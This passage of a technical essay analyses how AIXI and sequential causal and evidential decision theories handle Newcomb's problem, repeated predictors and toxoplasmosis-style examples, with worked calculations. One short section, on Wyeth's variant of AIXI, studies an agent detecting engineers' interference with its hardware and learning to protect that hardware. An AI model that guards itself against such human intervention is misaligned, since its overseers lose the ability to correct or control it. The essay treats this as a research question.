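If both boxes are transparent, AIXI sees the content before it chooses. The content is now part of a percept that comes before the action, so the chronological condition applies to it. Suppose AIXI waits during step 1, sees the box, and chooses in step 2. Every program in its class must then satisfy

ν(sees full ‖ wait, take one) = ν(sees full ‖ wait, take both)

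A program that computed the visible content from the later choice would violate this equation, so the class contains no such program. If AIXI sees a full box, it expects 1,000,000 dollars from taking one box and 1,001,000 from taking both. If it sees an empty box, it expects 0 dollars from taking one and 1,000 from taking both. It takes both boxes in either case, even if it would have taken only one had the box been opaque.

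This assumes that the box pays what it shows. A program in which visible money vanishes when the agent reaches for both boxes is chronological, and AIXI would leave the extra 1,000 dollars behind if such programs had a weight above 0.001. They have little to recommend them, though, since AIXI has presumably seen many objects stay where they were. (Letting the agent decide whether to look creates a further problem, which comes up later.)

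### Learning from repeated rounds

AIXI can learn more about the predictor if it plays the game many times and sees the payout after every round. Suppose that its actions vary irregularly and the box's contents always match them. A matching program gives each match a probability of 1, while a rival program that fills the box at random, with probability 0.5 in each round, gives each match a probability of 0.5. Under AIXI's update rule, the weight of the matching program relative to its rival therefore doubles every round.

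If the matching program starts with a weight of one in a million, its weight is about 0.0005 after nine rounds and 0.00102 after ten. The tenth round takes it past the threshold at which AIXI takes one box even in a single round. After twenty rounds its weight is about 0.51, and after thirty it is above 0.999.

The actions have to vary irregularly because other programs can explain a regular pattern. If the agent alternated between taking one box and taking both, a program that alternately filled the box and left it empty would fit just as well without reading any actions.

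Another program might fill the box whenever the agent took one box in the previous round. The agent's choice then affects what the box contains in the next round, but not in the current one. With two rounds left, taking one box and then both pays 999,000 dollars more than taking both boxes twice, because giving up 1,000 dollars in the first of these rounds fills the box in the second. Any causal decision theorist who believed this program described the environment would take one box in every round but the last.

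### An agent that never tries one box

AIXI does not try different actions just for variety. Suppose it starts by taking both boxes and, because the predictor is accurate, finds the opaque box empty. This rules out the program in which the box is always full. The matching program and the program in which the box is always empty both assigned this result probability 1, so the ratio of their weights does not change. If the agent keeps taking both boxes, it keeps finding the opaque box empty and learns nothing about what would have happened if it had taken only that box.

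Leike's convergence result covers only the policy an agent follows. Here the agent correctly expects 1,000 dollars a round but misses out on a million dollars.

AIXI does take the value of information into account, so it may try one box as an experiment. Suppose that n rounds remain, that the matching program has weight z, and that the always-empty program has the rest. The agent can take both boxes throughout, or it can take one box now and continue with whichever action the result favors. The values are

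- no trial: 1,000n
- one trial: z × 1,000,000n + (1 − z) × 1,000(n − 1)

The trial is worth more when z exceeds 1/(999n + 1), which is roughly 0.001/n. With one round left, this is the single-round threshold of 0.001. With 100 rounds left, the threshold is about one in 100,000. An agent that gives the matching program a weight of one in a million needs slightly more than 1,000 remaining rounds for the trial to be worthwhile.

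An agent in this position that has no reason to experiment now will never have one, because the number of remaining rounds falls while the weight stays the same. If discounting makes each round count for 1% less than the one before, the threshold stays at about 0.00001 however long the agent has been playing.

These figures are illustrative, because AIXI's hypothesis class contains infinitely many programs, some of which would change the numbers. For example, a program in which one-boxing brings a disaster could make AIXI avoid a trial that otherwise looked worthwhile.

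Simpler learners avoid the problem by occasionally choosing at random. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a robot that repeatedly decides whether to repair an undersea oil leak. The robot did 1,000 units better by not repairing the leak, whatever the other party did. But the other party's choice matched the robot's with a fixed probability, and the robot lost 4,000 units if only it made repairs and 2,000 if both did.

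Repairing has the higher expected payoff when the probability of a match is above 0.75. The learners faced the choice 10,000 times and took a random action with 10% probability. They learned to repair when a match was very likely and not to when it was very unlikely. Near 0.75, one learner ended up choosing more or less at random. The learners needed no theory of prediction because they only had to compare the average payoffs of two actions.

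### A correlation is an effect or nothing

AIXI gives each program the same weight whichever action it considers. Its probability that the box is full can therefore differ between the two actions only if some program with positive weight makes the box's content depend on the action. So an action-conditioned model can represent a correlation between the agent's action and a hidden fact only as an effect of the action.

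This restricts what AIXI can conclude from its evidence. Suppose it has good evidence that nobody has touched the box since yesterday, and also that the content always matches the choice. A person can accept both and infer a common cause, such as a trait that the predictor detected. They may then take both boxes on causal grounds or one box on evidential grounds. For AIXI, the two pieces of evidence support different programs, the first those in which the content is fixed and the second those in which it matches the action. AIXI averages over both kinds and takes the action with the higher total. If it takes one box, it gets the million when the predictor is accurate, but a causal decision theorist would say that it chose for a mistaken reason.

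### Predictors that know only the odds

A matching program is accurate when the predictor foresees the action itself. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a predictor that foresees only the agent's policy. If the agent randomizes, the predictor knows the probability of each action but not which one the agent will draw. They consider this more realistic for AI, because someone who has read a program's source code may know the probabilities of its actions without being able to predict its pseudo-random choices. They note that if the predictor instead forecasts the action with a fixed accuracy, the problem reduces to an ordinary one in which rewards depend on the action, which is the kind of problem Meyer and colleagues' robot faced.

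In their general setting, a Newcomblike decision process, rewards and changes of state can depend on the policy as well as the action. One of their examples is a self-driving car tested by switching at random between careful and aggressive driving. The test may favor careful driving because other drivers don't know which style the car is using on a given day. Once the car always drives carefully and people know it, they may start to cut it off, which removes some of the benefit.

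Their version of Newcomb's problem uses smaller prizes. The opaque box holds 10 or nothing, and the transparent box holds 5. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability p. The expected rewards are then

- for taking one box: 10p
- for taking both boxes: 10p + 5
- for the policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Always taking one box is the best policy, worth 10 compared with 5 for always taking both. But at every value of p, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one.

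Bell and colleagues analyze value-based learners, which estimate the reward of each action from experience and come to favor the one with the highest estimate. Suppose such a learner takes one box 95% of the time. Its reward averages 9.5 when it takes one box and 14.5 when it takes both, so it shifts toward taking both. The predictor then fills the box less often, and both averages fall. When the learner takes one box only 5% of the time, the averages are 0.5 and 5.5, which still favor taking both. This learner therefore learns to take both boxes from experiments that would teach AIXI to take one, if the predictor were predicting AIXI's action.

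### What value-based learners can converge to

Bell and colleagues adapt a concept from philosophical decision theory to describe the policies such learners can end up with. They call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing with certainty meets this condition. One-boxing fails because an agent known to take one box would gain 5 by taking both.

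Their main theorem concerns learners that eventually choose only the actions they rate highest and whose estimates become accurate if their policy converges. If such a learner's policy converges, it converges to one that is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. Standard learning rules meet the accuracy requirement if rewards depend continuously on the policy, the learning rates are suitable, and the learner never entirely stops exploring. These learners therefore cannot converge to one-boxing.

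A learner that stops exploring only has to meet the weaker condition that all the actions it still takes have equal expected rewards. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one-boxing. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a learner that settles on one box because it no longer has an accurate estimate of what taking both would pay. Too little exploration can thus keep such a learner one-boxing, whereas it can prevent AIXI from discovering the benefits of one-boxing.

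Bell and colleagues also prove that a strongly ratifiable policy always exists when rewards and changes of state depend continuously on the policy. But a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will choose and goes there. If surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, the best policy, and the only strongly ratifiable one, is to pick each city with probability 0.5, which is worth 5 on average. A learner that usually takes its top-rated action and explores occasionally never picks the two cities with equal probability, so it can't converge to any policy.

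Learners that choose more smoothly, giving higher probability to actions they rate better, often do better. In simulations of a modified Death in Damascus, they reliably found the best policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which even these learners almost surely fail to converge. Its only strongly ratifiable policy chooses each action with equal probability, and a learner near that policy tends to move away from it.

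A learner whose policy never settles may still take each action a stable share of the time. Bell and colleagues study learners that settle on one action at a time in single-state problems. They prove that if such a learner keeps taking several actions in stable proportions, those actions must be equally good when taken with certainty. They suspect that some learners never reach stable proportions either. They simulated rock-paper-scissors with a heavy penalty for losing, against an opponent that chose its moves with the learner's own probabilities, and the learners kept switching between actions in ever longer cycles.

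These theorems do not cover AIXI, which plans with a model of its environment; Bell and colleagues leave model-based learners for later work. AIXI also normally has a definite best action, so anyone who knows its policy and history can predict what it will do, and a matching program can be accurate. If AIXI instead had to choose by flipping a fair coin, and the predictor knew only the odds, the prediction and the action would differ in about half the rounds. The first mismatch would eliminate every matching program that allows no errors.

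### Learners that evaluate policies

A learner can avoid the tendency to two-box if it assigns values to policies instead of actions. Bell and colleagues note that earlier work usually took this approach and showed that such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those considered. In their example, a learner that compared the policies directly would find that one-boxing averages 10 and two-boxing averages 5.

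*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) considers environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. The paper argues that an agent needs to reflect on its own behavior to do well on average across many such environments, and proposes measuring this ability by testing agents on a battery of them.

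In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares policies in Newcomb's problem. Infra-Bayesian agents can keep a set of possible models without assigning probabilities to them, and choose the policy that does best under its least favorable model.

In this version the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 1. If the predictor's accuracy is α and the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Raising p by a small amount δ therefore adds 10(2α − 1)δ to the expected content of the opaque box and subtracts δ from the expected payoff from the transparent box. One-boxing is better when 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above this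 accuracy and both boxes below it. With the usual prizes of 1,000 and 1,000,000 dollars, the same calculation gives a threshold accuracy of 0.5005. This corresponds to the 49.95% error rate at which an EDT agent with an even prior is indifferent.

The worst-case rule probably contributes little to this result. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn about the game. It took one box because it chose among policies and its model described how the prediction depends on the policy. The experiment doesn't show how an agent could discover that dependence for itself.

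## One causal extension for an agent inside its own model

AIXI cannot represent a trait that influences both its own choice and the contents of the box, because its hypotheses assign no probabilities to its actions. Everitt and colleagues study agents that can, using physicalistic models in which the agent's own actions are events with causes in the world. In one of their examples, looking at cat pictures is a way to procrastinate and may also be a sign that the air in the room is bad. An agent with such a model has to decide when an action is a choice and when it is evidence.

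### A joint model of states, actions and percepts

The agent has a single joint distribution, written μ (mu), over the hidden state and all its actions and percepts. It extends the one-shot formula P(s) P(a|s) P(e|s,a) by adding two factors for every step:

μ(s, a₁e₁a₂e₂…) = μ(s) × μ(a₁|s) μ(e₁|s,a₁) × μ(a₂|s,a₁e₁) μ(e₂|s,a₁e₁a₂) × …

The rules of probability allow any joint distribution to take this form. Everitt and colleagues also require the factors to follow the order of causes. In their causal graph, arrows run from the hidden state to every action and percept, and from each action and percept to everything later. No arrow leads into the hidden state, so the agent's actions cannot change it, though both actions and percepts can carry information about it.

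For example, suppose a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and later makes them ill. The hidden state s is "infected" or "healthy", and μ(a₁|s) is the probability that the agent pets a kitten given s.

The action probabilities in μ express the agent's uncertainty about what it will do. They are distinct from its policy, since Everitt and colleagues consider only deterministic policies. The two can disagree, partly because the environment contains the agent and may alter its program, so that it does something it had not planned. They assume that μ is still accurate wherever it matters, because they want to study problems of planning rather than poor modeling.

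### Why no action may have probability zero

The model must give every action a probability above zero in every hidden state and after every history that is possible in that state. Otherwise, as with one-shot EDT, conditioning on an excluded action would require dividing by zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of their environment, illustrates this with a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. If the agent knows that it will take the five, it cannot calculate what to expect given that it takes the ten.

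An agent that intervenes on its next action avoids this division, since the intervention removes the action's probability from the calculation. It still needs the condition because, one step later, it will condition on a history that includes the action.

A positive probability makes the calculation possible, but the result may still be a poor basis for choosing an action. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it goes right, the agent is probably damaged and can expect other bad consequences. If it goes left for this reason, it is making a mistake, because an undamaged agent could go right without those consequences.

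### Plans the agent will keep

Everitt and colleagues give the agent a fixed lifetime of m steps, and it cares only about the sum of the utilities of its percepts up to step m. The fixed end helps make its plans time-consistent, meaning that the agent will still want to follow them at every later step.

Suppose an agent holds a voucher that it can cash once, for one dollar at step 1, two dollars at step 2, and so on. If it always considers only the current step and the next one, it plans at step 1 to cash the voucher at step 2. At step 2 it also considers step 3, when the voucher will be worth more, so it waits again. It never cashes the voucher, although at every step it plans to do so at the next one. With a fixed lifetime of ten steps, it plans from the beginning to cash the voucher at step 10, and does.

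A fixed lifetime is not enough if the agent's way of forming expectations changes between planning and acting. Everitt and colleagues therefore calculate values recursively. The agent first works out the best action for every situation that could arise at step m. It then does the same for step m − 1, assuming it will act at step m as just calculated, and continues back to the present. A policy is optimal and time-consistent if, after every possible history, it picks an action with the highest value calculated this way.

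### Sequential causal decision theory

Sequential causal decision theory (SCDT) intervenes on the next action at each step of this recursion. If h is the history so far, a the next action and e the percept that follows, the value of a is

V(h,a) = Σₑ μ(e|h,do(a)) × (u(e) + V(h,a,e))

Here V(h,a,e) is the value of continuing with the policy from the new history, and it is zero once the agent's lifetime is over.

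The prediction μ(e|h,do(a)) has a simple form when written out over the hidden state. Without an intervention, the joint probability of the state, the history, the action and the percept is μ(s,h) μ(a|s,h) μ(e|s,h,a). The do-operator deletes the middle factor. Adding up over the states and dividing by μ(h), which an intervention on a later action cannot affect, gives

μ(e|h,do(a)) = Σₛ μ(s|h) μ(e|s,h,a)

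If the agent makes only one decision, h is empty and this is the one-shot causal formula. The action-evidential theory, SAEDT, uses μ(s|h,a) instead of μ(s|h). SCDT and SAEDT therefore assign different probabilities to the next percept only if they assign different probabilities to the hidden state.

### Intervening on the whole policy

Under SCDT, an agent intervenes only on its next action. It could instead intervene on all its remaining actions at once, so that each follows its policy π. Everitt and colleagues prove that this does not change the prediction of the next percept.

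The proof is short. Take the case with one further step, in which the policy responds to the percept e with an action a′, and a percept e′ follows. Intervening on both actions deletes both of their probabilities, which leaves

μ(e,e′|h,do(π)) = Σₛ μ(s|h) μ(e|s,h,a) μ(e′|s,h,a,e,a′)

To predict e alone, add up over all values of e′. Only the last factor contains e′, and its values add up to one whatever a′ is, because some percept has to occur. The last factor therefore disappears:

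μ(e|h,do(π)) = Σₛ μ(s|h) μ(e|s,h,a) = μ(e|h,do(a))

With more steps, the same argument removes the last percept, then the one before it, until only e remains.

Conditioning on the policy would keep the factor μ(a′|s,h,a,e), which can be larger in some hidden states than in others, so the planned response a′ would be evidence about the state even before the agent made it. This is why evidential decision theory has two sequential versions, while replacing do(a) with do(π) in the definition of SCDT gives the same theory.

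The proof requires the percept probabilities to add up to one. For AIXI's semimeasures they may add up to less, so the sum over future percepts could depend on later actions.

### A graph with a node for the policy

The proof also depends on the graph having no node for the rule that produces the agent's actions. Without one, the agent cannot work out what would happen if its rule were different. Everitt and colleagues' intervention on a policy fixes each future action separately and does not change the hidden state or anything a predictor has learned. But someone who reads a program's source code learns the rule that produces its actions, and the predictor in Aryal and colleagues' experiment reads the agent's policy in this way.

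*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses mechanised causal graphs, in which every variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, that sets the variable's probabilities given its other causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In the paper's graph of Newcomb's problem, the decision rule has one arrow to the action and another to the mechanism of the prediction.

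There are now two different interventions:

- Setting the action cuts the arrow from the rule to the action. The prediction stays as it was, and the agent takes both boxes.
- Setting the rule changes the action and the prediction together, and the agent takes one box.

If the predictor is right 99% of the time under either rule, each rule has the same value as the corresponding action under EDT, but here the agent counts the better odds as an effect of its rule. MacDermott and colleagues call this theory updateless CDT and note that others have discussed it under names such as policy-CDT.

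Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, draw a similar distinction for situations with several agents. A post-policy intervention changes an action after everyone has chosen a rule. A pre-policy intervention comes before they choose, so the others can adapt to it. In their example, a worker decides whether to go to university and a firm's hiring system decides whether to offer a job. If someone forces the worker to go without the firm's knowledge, the hiring rule stays the same, and the worker's expected utility may be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5, depending on the rules the two had chosen. If a lottery that the firm knows about decides who goes, the firm can no longer learn anything about the worker from a degree, so its best response is to hire everyone, which gives the worker 4.25. Hammond and colleagues stress that the two kinds of intervention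 differ in what the other agents know when they choose, not in the order of moves.

A causal decision theorist can object that the predictor has already read the rule by the time the agent faces the boxes. Setting the rule would mean changing the past, and an agent in front of the boxes can only choose an action. MacDermott and colleagues describe two experiments that make the disagreement more concrete. To estimate what CDT needs to know, an experimenter would randomly assign actions to agents facing the problem, in a way the predictor could not foresee. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would randomly assign decision rules and let the predictor respond to them. Both experiments have clear results, and the dispute is over which resembles the agent's own choice. The first seems closer to standing in front of the boxes, and the second to programming the agent.

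Sjölander keeps CDT's intervention on the action but adds a node for the agent's decision theory. His CDT agents take both boxes whether or not this node has an arrow to the prediction. The arrow matters to a policymaker deciding which theory to promote in a population. With the usual prizes, evidential agents do better on average if making everyone evidential instead of causal lowers the probability of a two-boxing prediction by more than 0.001. If the theory has no effect on the prediction, causal agents do better by 1,000 dollars.

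Adding a node also raises the question of what it means to set it. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with identical source code. If setting the node changes only what the agent's own copy of the code does, the twin's behavior stays fixed and updateless CDT defects, but if it changes what the code does wherever it runs, the agent should cooperate. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the second interpretation requires a notion of "logical" causation, and nobody can yet say how an agent could learn such effects by observation or experiment. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores this logical connection between the two players.

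MacDermott and colleagues consider only a single decision, and Sjölander leaves repeated decisions to future research. A sequential theory with a policy node would also have to specify whether the agent keeps using its percepts when it evaluates a rule. MacDermott and colleagues argue that an agent that wants to act as it would have committed to act must both choose a rule and stop conditioning on what it has observed. So CDT may have only one sequential extension in Everitt and colleagues' graph, but a graph with a policy node allows others.

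### Past actions as evidence

SCDT and AIXI both leave their belief about the world unchanged while they consider the next action. They part ways once they have taken it. After one step, SCDT's belief about the hidden state is proportional to

μ(s) μ(a|s) μ(e|s,a)

The middle factor is the probability of the action in that state. SCDT's intervention removes this factor from the prediction of e, but it returns once the action is part of the history. AIXI's update has no such factor, so AIXI learns only from percepts.

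The parasite can serve as an illustration. Suppose that the agent is infected with probability 0.5, and that it pets a kitten with probability 0.8 if infected and 0.2 if healthy. It pets the kitten and receives a percept that is equally likely in either state. It can now pay 6 units of utility for a treatment that is certain to work, or take its chances with an illness that costs 10. By Bayes' rule, SCDT's belief that it is infected is

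(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

| | Belief in infection | Expected cost without treatment | Cost of treatment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCDT | 0.8 | 8 | 6 | Pay |
| Agent that ignores its past action | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | Don't pay |

If the petting probabilities are accurate, SCDT makes the better choice. Four in five agents that pet the kitten are infected, so without treatment they lose 8 on average. SCDT also updates its belief after each choice. Petting a second kitten would raise its credence that it is infected to 0.94, while refusing the second one would bring it back to 0.5.

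AIXI would behave like the agent in the second row unless it gave enough weight to programs in which petting causes the illness.

The case for SCDT here depends on the figures of 0.8 and 0.2 being true of this particular agent. If the agent petted the kitten because of a calculation that would have come out the same without the parasite, the petting is no evidence of infection, and an agent following SCDT gets treated for no good reason.

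Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI, a universal agent with a joint distribution over actions and percepts, goes further than SCDT by counting the action under consideration as evidence, as well as its past actions. This makes it closer to SAEDT.

### When the evidence enters the plan

Because SCDT counts an action as evidence once it has taken it, its plans have to allow for this. Let petting the kitten be worth 1 unit, and consider the agent before it has decided whether to pet. If it pets, it will believe in the infection with probability 0.8 and pay for the treatment. If it doesn't, its belief will be 0.2 and it will go without. The recursion therefore gives

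- petting: 1 − 6 = −5
- not petting: 0 − 0.2 × 10 = −2

An agent using SCDT doesn't pet the kitten because petting would be evidence of infection, even though it doesn't affect whether the agent is infected. Causal decision theorists reject this kind of reasoning.

An SCDT agent's choice also depends on when the illness appears. Suppose there is no treatment. If the illness appears in the next percept, the agent uses the belief of 0.5 for both actions and pets the kitten, because petting is worth 1 − 5 = −4 and not petting is worth −5. If the illness appears one step later, after an uninformative percept, petting is worth 1 − 8 = −7 and not petting is worth −2, so the agent doesn't pet the kitten.

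The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the payout comes one step after the choice and the percept in between reveals nothing. When SCDT evaluates the payout, it conditions its belief about the box on the earlier choice, so it values the options as EDT does and takes one box if the predictor is accurate.

None of this conflicts with Everitt and colleagues' proof, which concerns only the next percept. But they overstate the reason there is only one causal extension when they say that a causal agent doesn't consider its own actions evidence at all. Under their definition, an action is evidence for every percept after the next one.

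One alternative is to evaluate the whole remaining sequence of percepts under a single intervention on all the remaining actions. With treatment available again, the agent would then keep its belief in the infection at 0.5 throughout the plan. Its best plan would be to pet the kitten and refuse the treatment, which is worth 1 − 5 = −4. But after petting the kitten, it would believe in the infection with probability 0.8 and accept the treatment after all, so the plan is not time-consistent. An agent that never counts its actions as evidence avoids this problem, since after petting the kitten it would still assign the infection probability 0.5 and refuse the treatment as planned.

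### A version of AIXI that recomputes its actions

Ignoring past actions also has a drawback. Suppose engineers put electrodes into the computer that runs AIXI and make it take actions it would not have chosen. As in the cleanup robot example, AIXI never concludes that something interfered with its choices, so it may not learn to protect its hardware.

Wyeth has proposed a variant of AIXI that can detect the interference. Before each decision, the variant computes what it would have done at every earlier step. It computes its first action from scratch, its second from that action and the actual first percept, and so on up to the present. It then plans from the computed actions and the percepts it really received, ignoring the actions that actually occurred.

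The method helps if the percepts show what the agent did, for instance through a camera pointed at its arm. If the agent computes the action "left" and the camera shows the arm moving right, programs in which something can redirect the arm gain weight. Wyeth proves that when something interferes with the variant's actions, the variant gets the same expected reward as ordinary AIXI would get in an environment with that interference built into its rules. If the agent learns from harmless tampering that changes to its hardware alter how its arm moves, it can infer that crushing the hardware would be worse.

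The variant and SCDT draw different conclusions when the agent sees its hand petting the kitten. The variant could suspect a parasite if it had computed that it would leave the kitten alone, but it would learn nothing if it had computed that it would pet the kitten. SCDT becomes more confident that it is infected in either case, because it uses only the probability of petting in each state and never checks what it would have chosen.

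A real machine could only approximate AIXI's choices, with better approximations as its computing power grew, and how the method would work for such a machine is less clear. Wyeth suggests that the machine might mistake its earlier, cruder choices for interference and conclude that more computing power would reduce the interference, but he has not been able to prove this.

### What belongs in the hidden state

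SCDT's choices depend on a modeling decision that doesn't affect SAEDT or SPEDT. When the agent is uncertain about a percept, the modeler can attribute this to a hidden state or to chance in the environment. Everitt and colleagues show how much this matters by merging all the hidden states of a model μ into a single state s₀:

μ′(s₀, history) = Σₛ μ(s, history)

The new model μ′ gives every history of actions and percepts the same probability as before. SAEDT and SPEDT use only these probabilities, so they make the same choices in both models, but SCDT's choices can change. Because μ′ has only one state, no action can be evidence about which state is the true one. Intervening on the next action therefore gives the same prediction as conditioning on it, so SCDT agrees with SAEDT in μ′.

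For Newcomb's problem with an even prior and a 1% error rate, SCDT's values are:

| Model | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| "Full" and "empty" as hidden states | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| One merged state | 990,000 | 11,000 |

In the merged model, the payout is a chance event whose odds depend on the action. AIXI's matching programs make the same predictions if they allow for a 1% error. But AIXI's weights determine how much such a model counts, while for SCDT the modeler has to choose between the two models. There is no general principle for making this choice, and Everitt and colleagues describe the problem as an open question.

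Their requirement that the graph be causal does narrow the options. If an experimenter assigned choices at random without the predictor's knowledge, the opaque box would be full equally often for one-boxers and two-boxers. The merged model predicts a full box for 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers, so it is wrong about the effects of the action. By this standard, any fact that influences both the agent's actions and its percepts belongs in the hidden state. But the agent cannot find such facts by studying its own history, because each history has the same probability under both models, so it needs causal knowledge from another source.

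In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), which Everitt and colleagues cite on this question, Soares and Fallenstein call CDT underspecified because it is not obvious how to build the graph. CDT needs a single node for the agent's action, but an accurate physical description would contain only transistors or neurons. Grouping some of them into an action node can discard information that matters. For instance, a computer might overheat if it chose an action that took a lot of computation, and a graph without the transistors may leave this out.

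The boundary is hardest to draw when the agent's program runs in more than one place. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent with a copy might think it controls both or only itself, depending on where it draws the boundary. Suppose a predictor forecasts the agent's choice by running such a copy. A causal agent would take one box if the modeler put the copy's output in the same node as the agent's action, but both boxes if the modeler put it in the hidden state.

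## Two evidential extensions, by action and by policy

SCDT counts an action as evidence only after the agent has taken it, whereas an evidential agent also counts the action it is considering. In a one-shot problem there is only one such action, but over several steps the agent also has plans for later actions, and these may be evidence too. Sequential action-evidential decision theory (SAEDT) conditions on the next action alone, while sequential policy-evidential decision theory (SPEDT) conditions on the whole remaining policy. Everitt and colleagues define both and show that they give different answers about whether to see a doctor.

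### The toxoplasmosis problem

Their example extends the toxoplasmosis problem, which they take from Alex Altair. It is the smoking lesion problem with a parasite in place of the lesion, because smoking is now known to cause cancer. Newcomb's problem can give the impression that EDT is generally better than CDT, and they include this example to counter it.

Someone hands the agent a kitten. The numbers are those of the earlier parasite example: half of all agents are infected, and infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8, healthy ones with probability 0.2. The four possible outcomes are worth:

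| | Infected | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | −9 | 1 |
| Don't pet | −10 | 0 |

EDT uses an infection probability of 0.8 for petting and 0.2 for not petting, so it values petting at −7 and not petting at −2. CDT uses 0.5 for both, which gives −4 for petting and −5 for not petting.

The EDT agent leaves the kitten alone and the CDT agent pets it. As in Newcomb's problem, one action is better by the same amount in both hidden states, but EDT recommends the other. Petting raises the probability of infection by 0.6, which EDT counts as 6 units of bad news, so an EDT agent would pet the kitten only if petting were worth more than 6 units.

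### Conditioning on the next action

SAEDT applies the one-shot evidential formula at every step. In the notation used for SCDT, the value of an action a after the history h is

V(h,a) = Σₑ μ(e|h,a) × (u(e) + V(h,a,e))

The only change from SCDT is that a replaces do(a) in the prediction of the next percept. The agent again calculates these values backward from its last step.

An SAEDT agent plans its later actions and includes their consequences in V(h,a,e), the value of continuing after the next percept. But it does not use those planned actions as evidence when it predicts the next percept. It uses each one as evidence only at the step of the plan where that action comes next.

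### Conditioning on the whole policy

SPEDT adds the rest of the policy to the condition:

V(h,a) = Σₑ μ(e|h,a,π′) × (u(e) + V(h,a,e))

Here π′ stands for the event that every later action, up to the last step m, is the one the policy π gives for the history at that point. This event is a set of histories. If the policy is to take an umbrella when it rains and leave it at home otherwise, the event contains only the histories with both rain and an umbrella and those with neither.

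The definition of conditional probability shows how this changes the prediction:

μ(e|h,a,π′) = μ(e|h,a) × μ(π′|h,a,e) / μ(π′|h,a)

The first factor is SAEDT's prediction. SPEDT multiplies it by the probability that the agent will follow the policy if e occurs, then rescales the results to sum to one. Compared with SAEDT, this gives more probability to percepts after which the agent is likely to follow the policy, and less to others.

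At the last step no later actions remain, so π′ imposes no condition and the two theories coincide. (Everitt and colleagues give the condition for this as m = t + 1, where t is the current step. By their own definitions it should be m = t, since at m = t + 1 there is still one more action to condition on. Their doctor example starts at t = 1 with m = 2, and the theories disagree there.)

SPEDT also depends on the finite lifetime in a way that SAEDT does not. Because the model gives every action a positive probability, the agent has a positive probability of following any policy for a finite number of steps. Over an infinite lifetime, this probability is typically zero, so conditioning on a policy would mean dividing by zero. For example, if the model gives each planned action a probability of 0.9, the agent follows the plan for 100 steps with probability 0.00003, and this probability approaches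 zero as the number of steps grows. It stays above zero only if the agent's uncertainty about its own actions fades quickly enough.

### The doctor and the kitten

In the sequential toxoplasmosis problem, the agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 units and removes any parasite. In the model, infected and healthy agents are equally likely to go, so this decision is not in itself evidence about infection.

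If the agent skips the doctor and is infected, it falls ill at once with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 it first meets a kitten. A healthy agent always meets a kitten. The agent then decides whether to pet it, with the same probabilities and payoffs as in the one-shot problem. An infected agent falls ill after that choice if it has not done so already. Given that the agent skips the doctor, the possibilities before any petting are

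- infected and ill at once: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
- infected and meets a kitten: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1
- healthy and meets a kitten: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Meeting a kitten is good news, since it lowers the probability of infection from 1/2 to 0.1/0.6 = 1/6. If the agent then leaves the kitten alone, the probability falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/21

If it pets the kitten, the probability rises to 4/9. Since only one decision remains, SAEDT and SPEDT value the options identically:

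- petting: 4/9 × (−9) + 5/9 × 1 = −31/9, or about −3.44
- not petting: 1/21 × (−10) = −10/21, or about −0.48

Both kinds of agent would leave the kitten alone. They can now compare seeing the doctor, which is worth −4, with skipping the doctor and not petting the kitten.

SAEDT predicts the first percept from the decision to skip the doctor alone. Illness has probability 0.4 and a kitten 0.6, so skipping is worth

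0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −30/7, or about −4.29

The SAEDT agent sees the doctor.

SPEDT weights each percept by the probability that the agent then follows its plan. After meeting a kitten, the agent leaves it alone with probability 1/6 × 0.2 + 5/6 × 0.8 = 0.7. After falling ill it has nothing left to decide, but the formal model still needs a second action. In the code that accompanies the paper, Leike and Everitt fill this gap with two "empty actions" that have no effect, and give each a probability of 0.5. The weights are therefore 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 for immediate illness and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 for a kitten. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 10/31 and 21/31, and skipping is worth

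10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) = −110/31, or about −3.55

The SPEDT agent stays at home.

The paper's appendix contains two slips here. It first prints the probability of immediate illness as 20/31, although the calculation that follows uses the correct 10/31. It also attributes the result to the SPEDT agent relying on the fact that it would pet the cat, when the agent actually relies on not petting it.

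The appendix leaves out SCDT, but the code includes it. An SCDT agent that meets a kitten keeps its belief in the infection at 1/6 whichever action it considers. Petting is then worth 1/6 × (−9) + 5/6 × 1 = −2/3 and not petting −5/3, so the agent would pet the kitten. Skipping the doctor is worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−2/3) = −4.4

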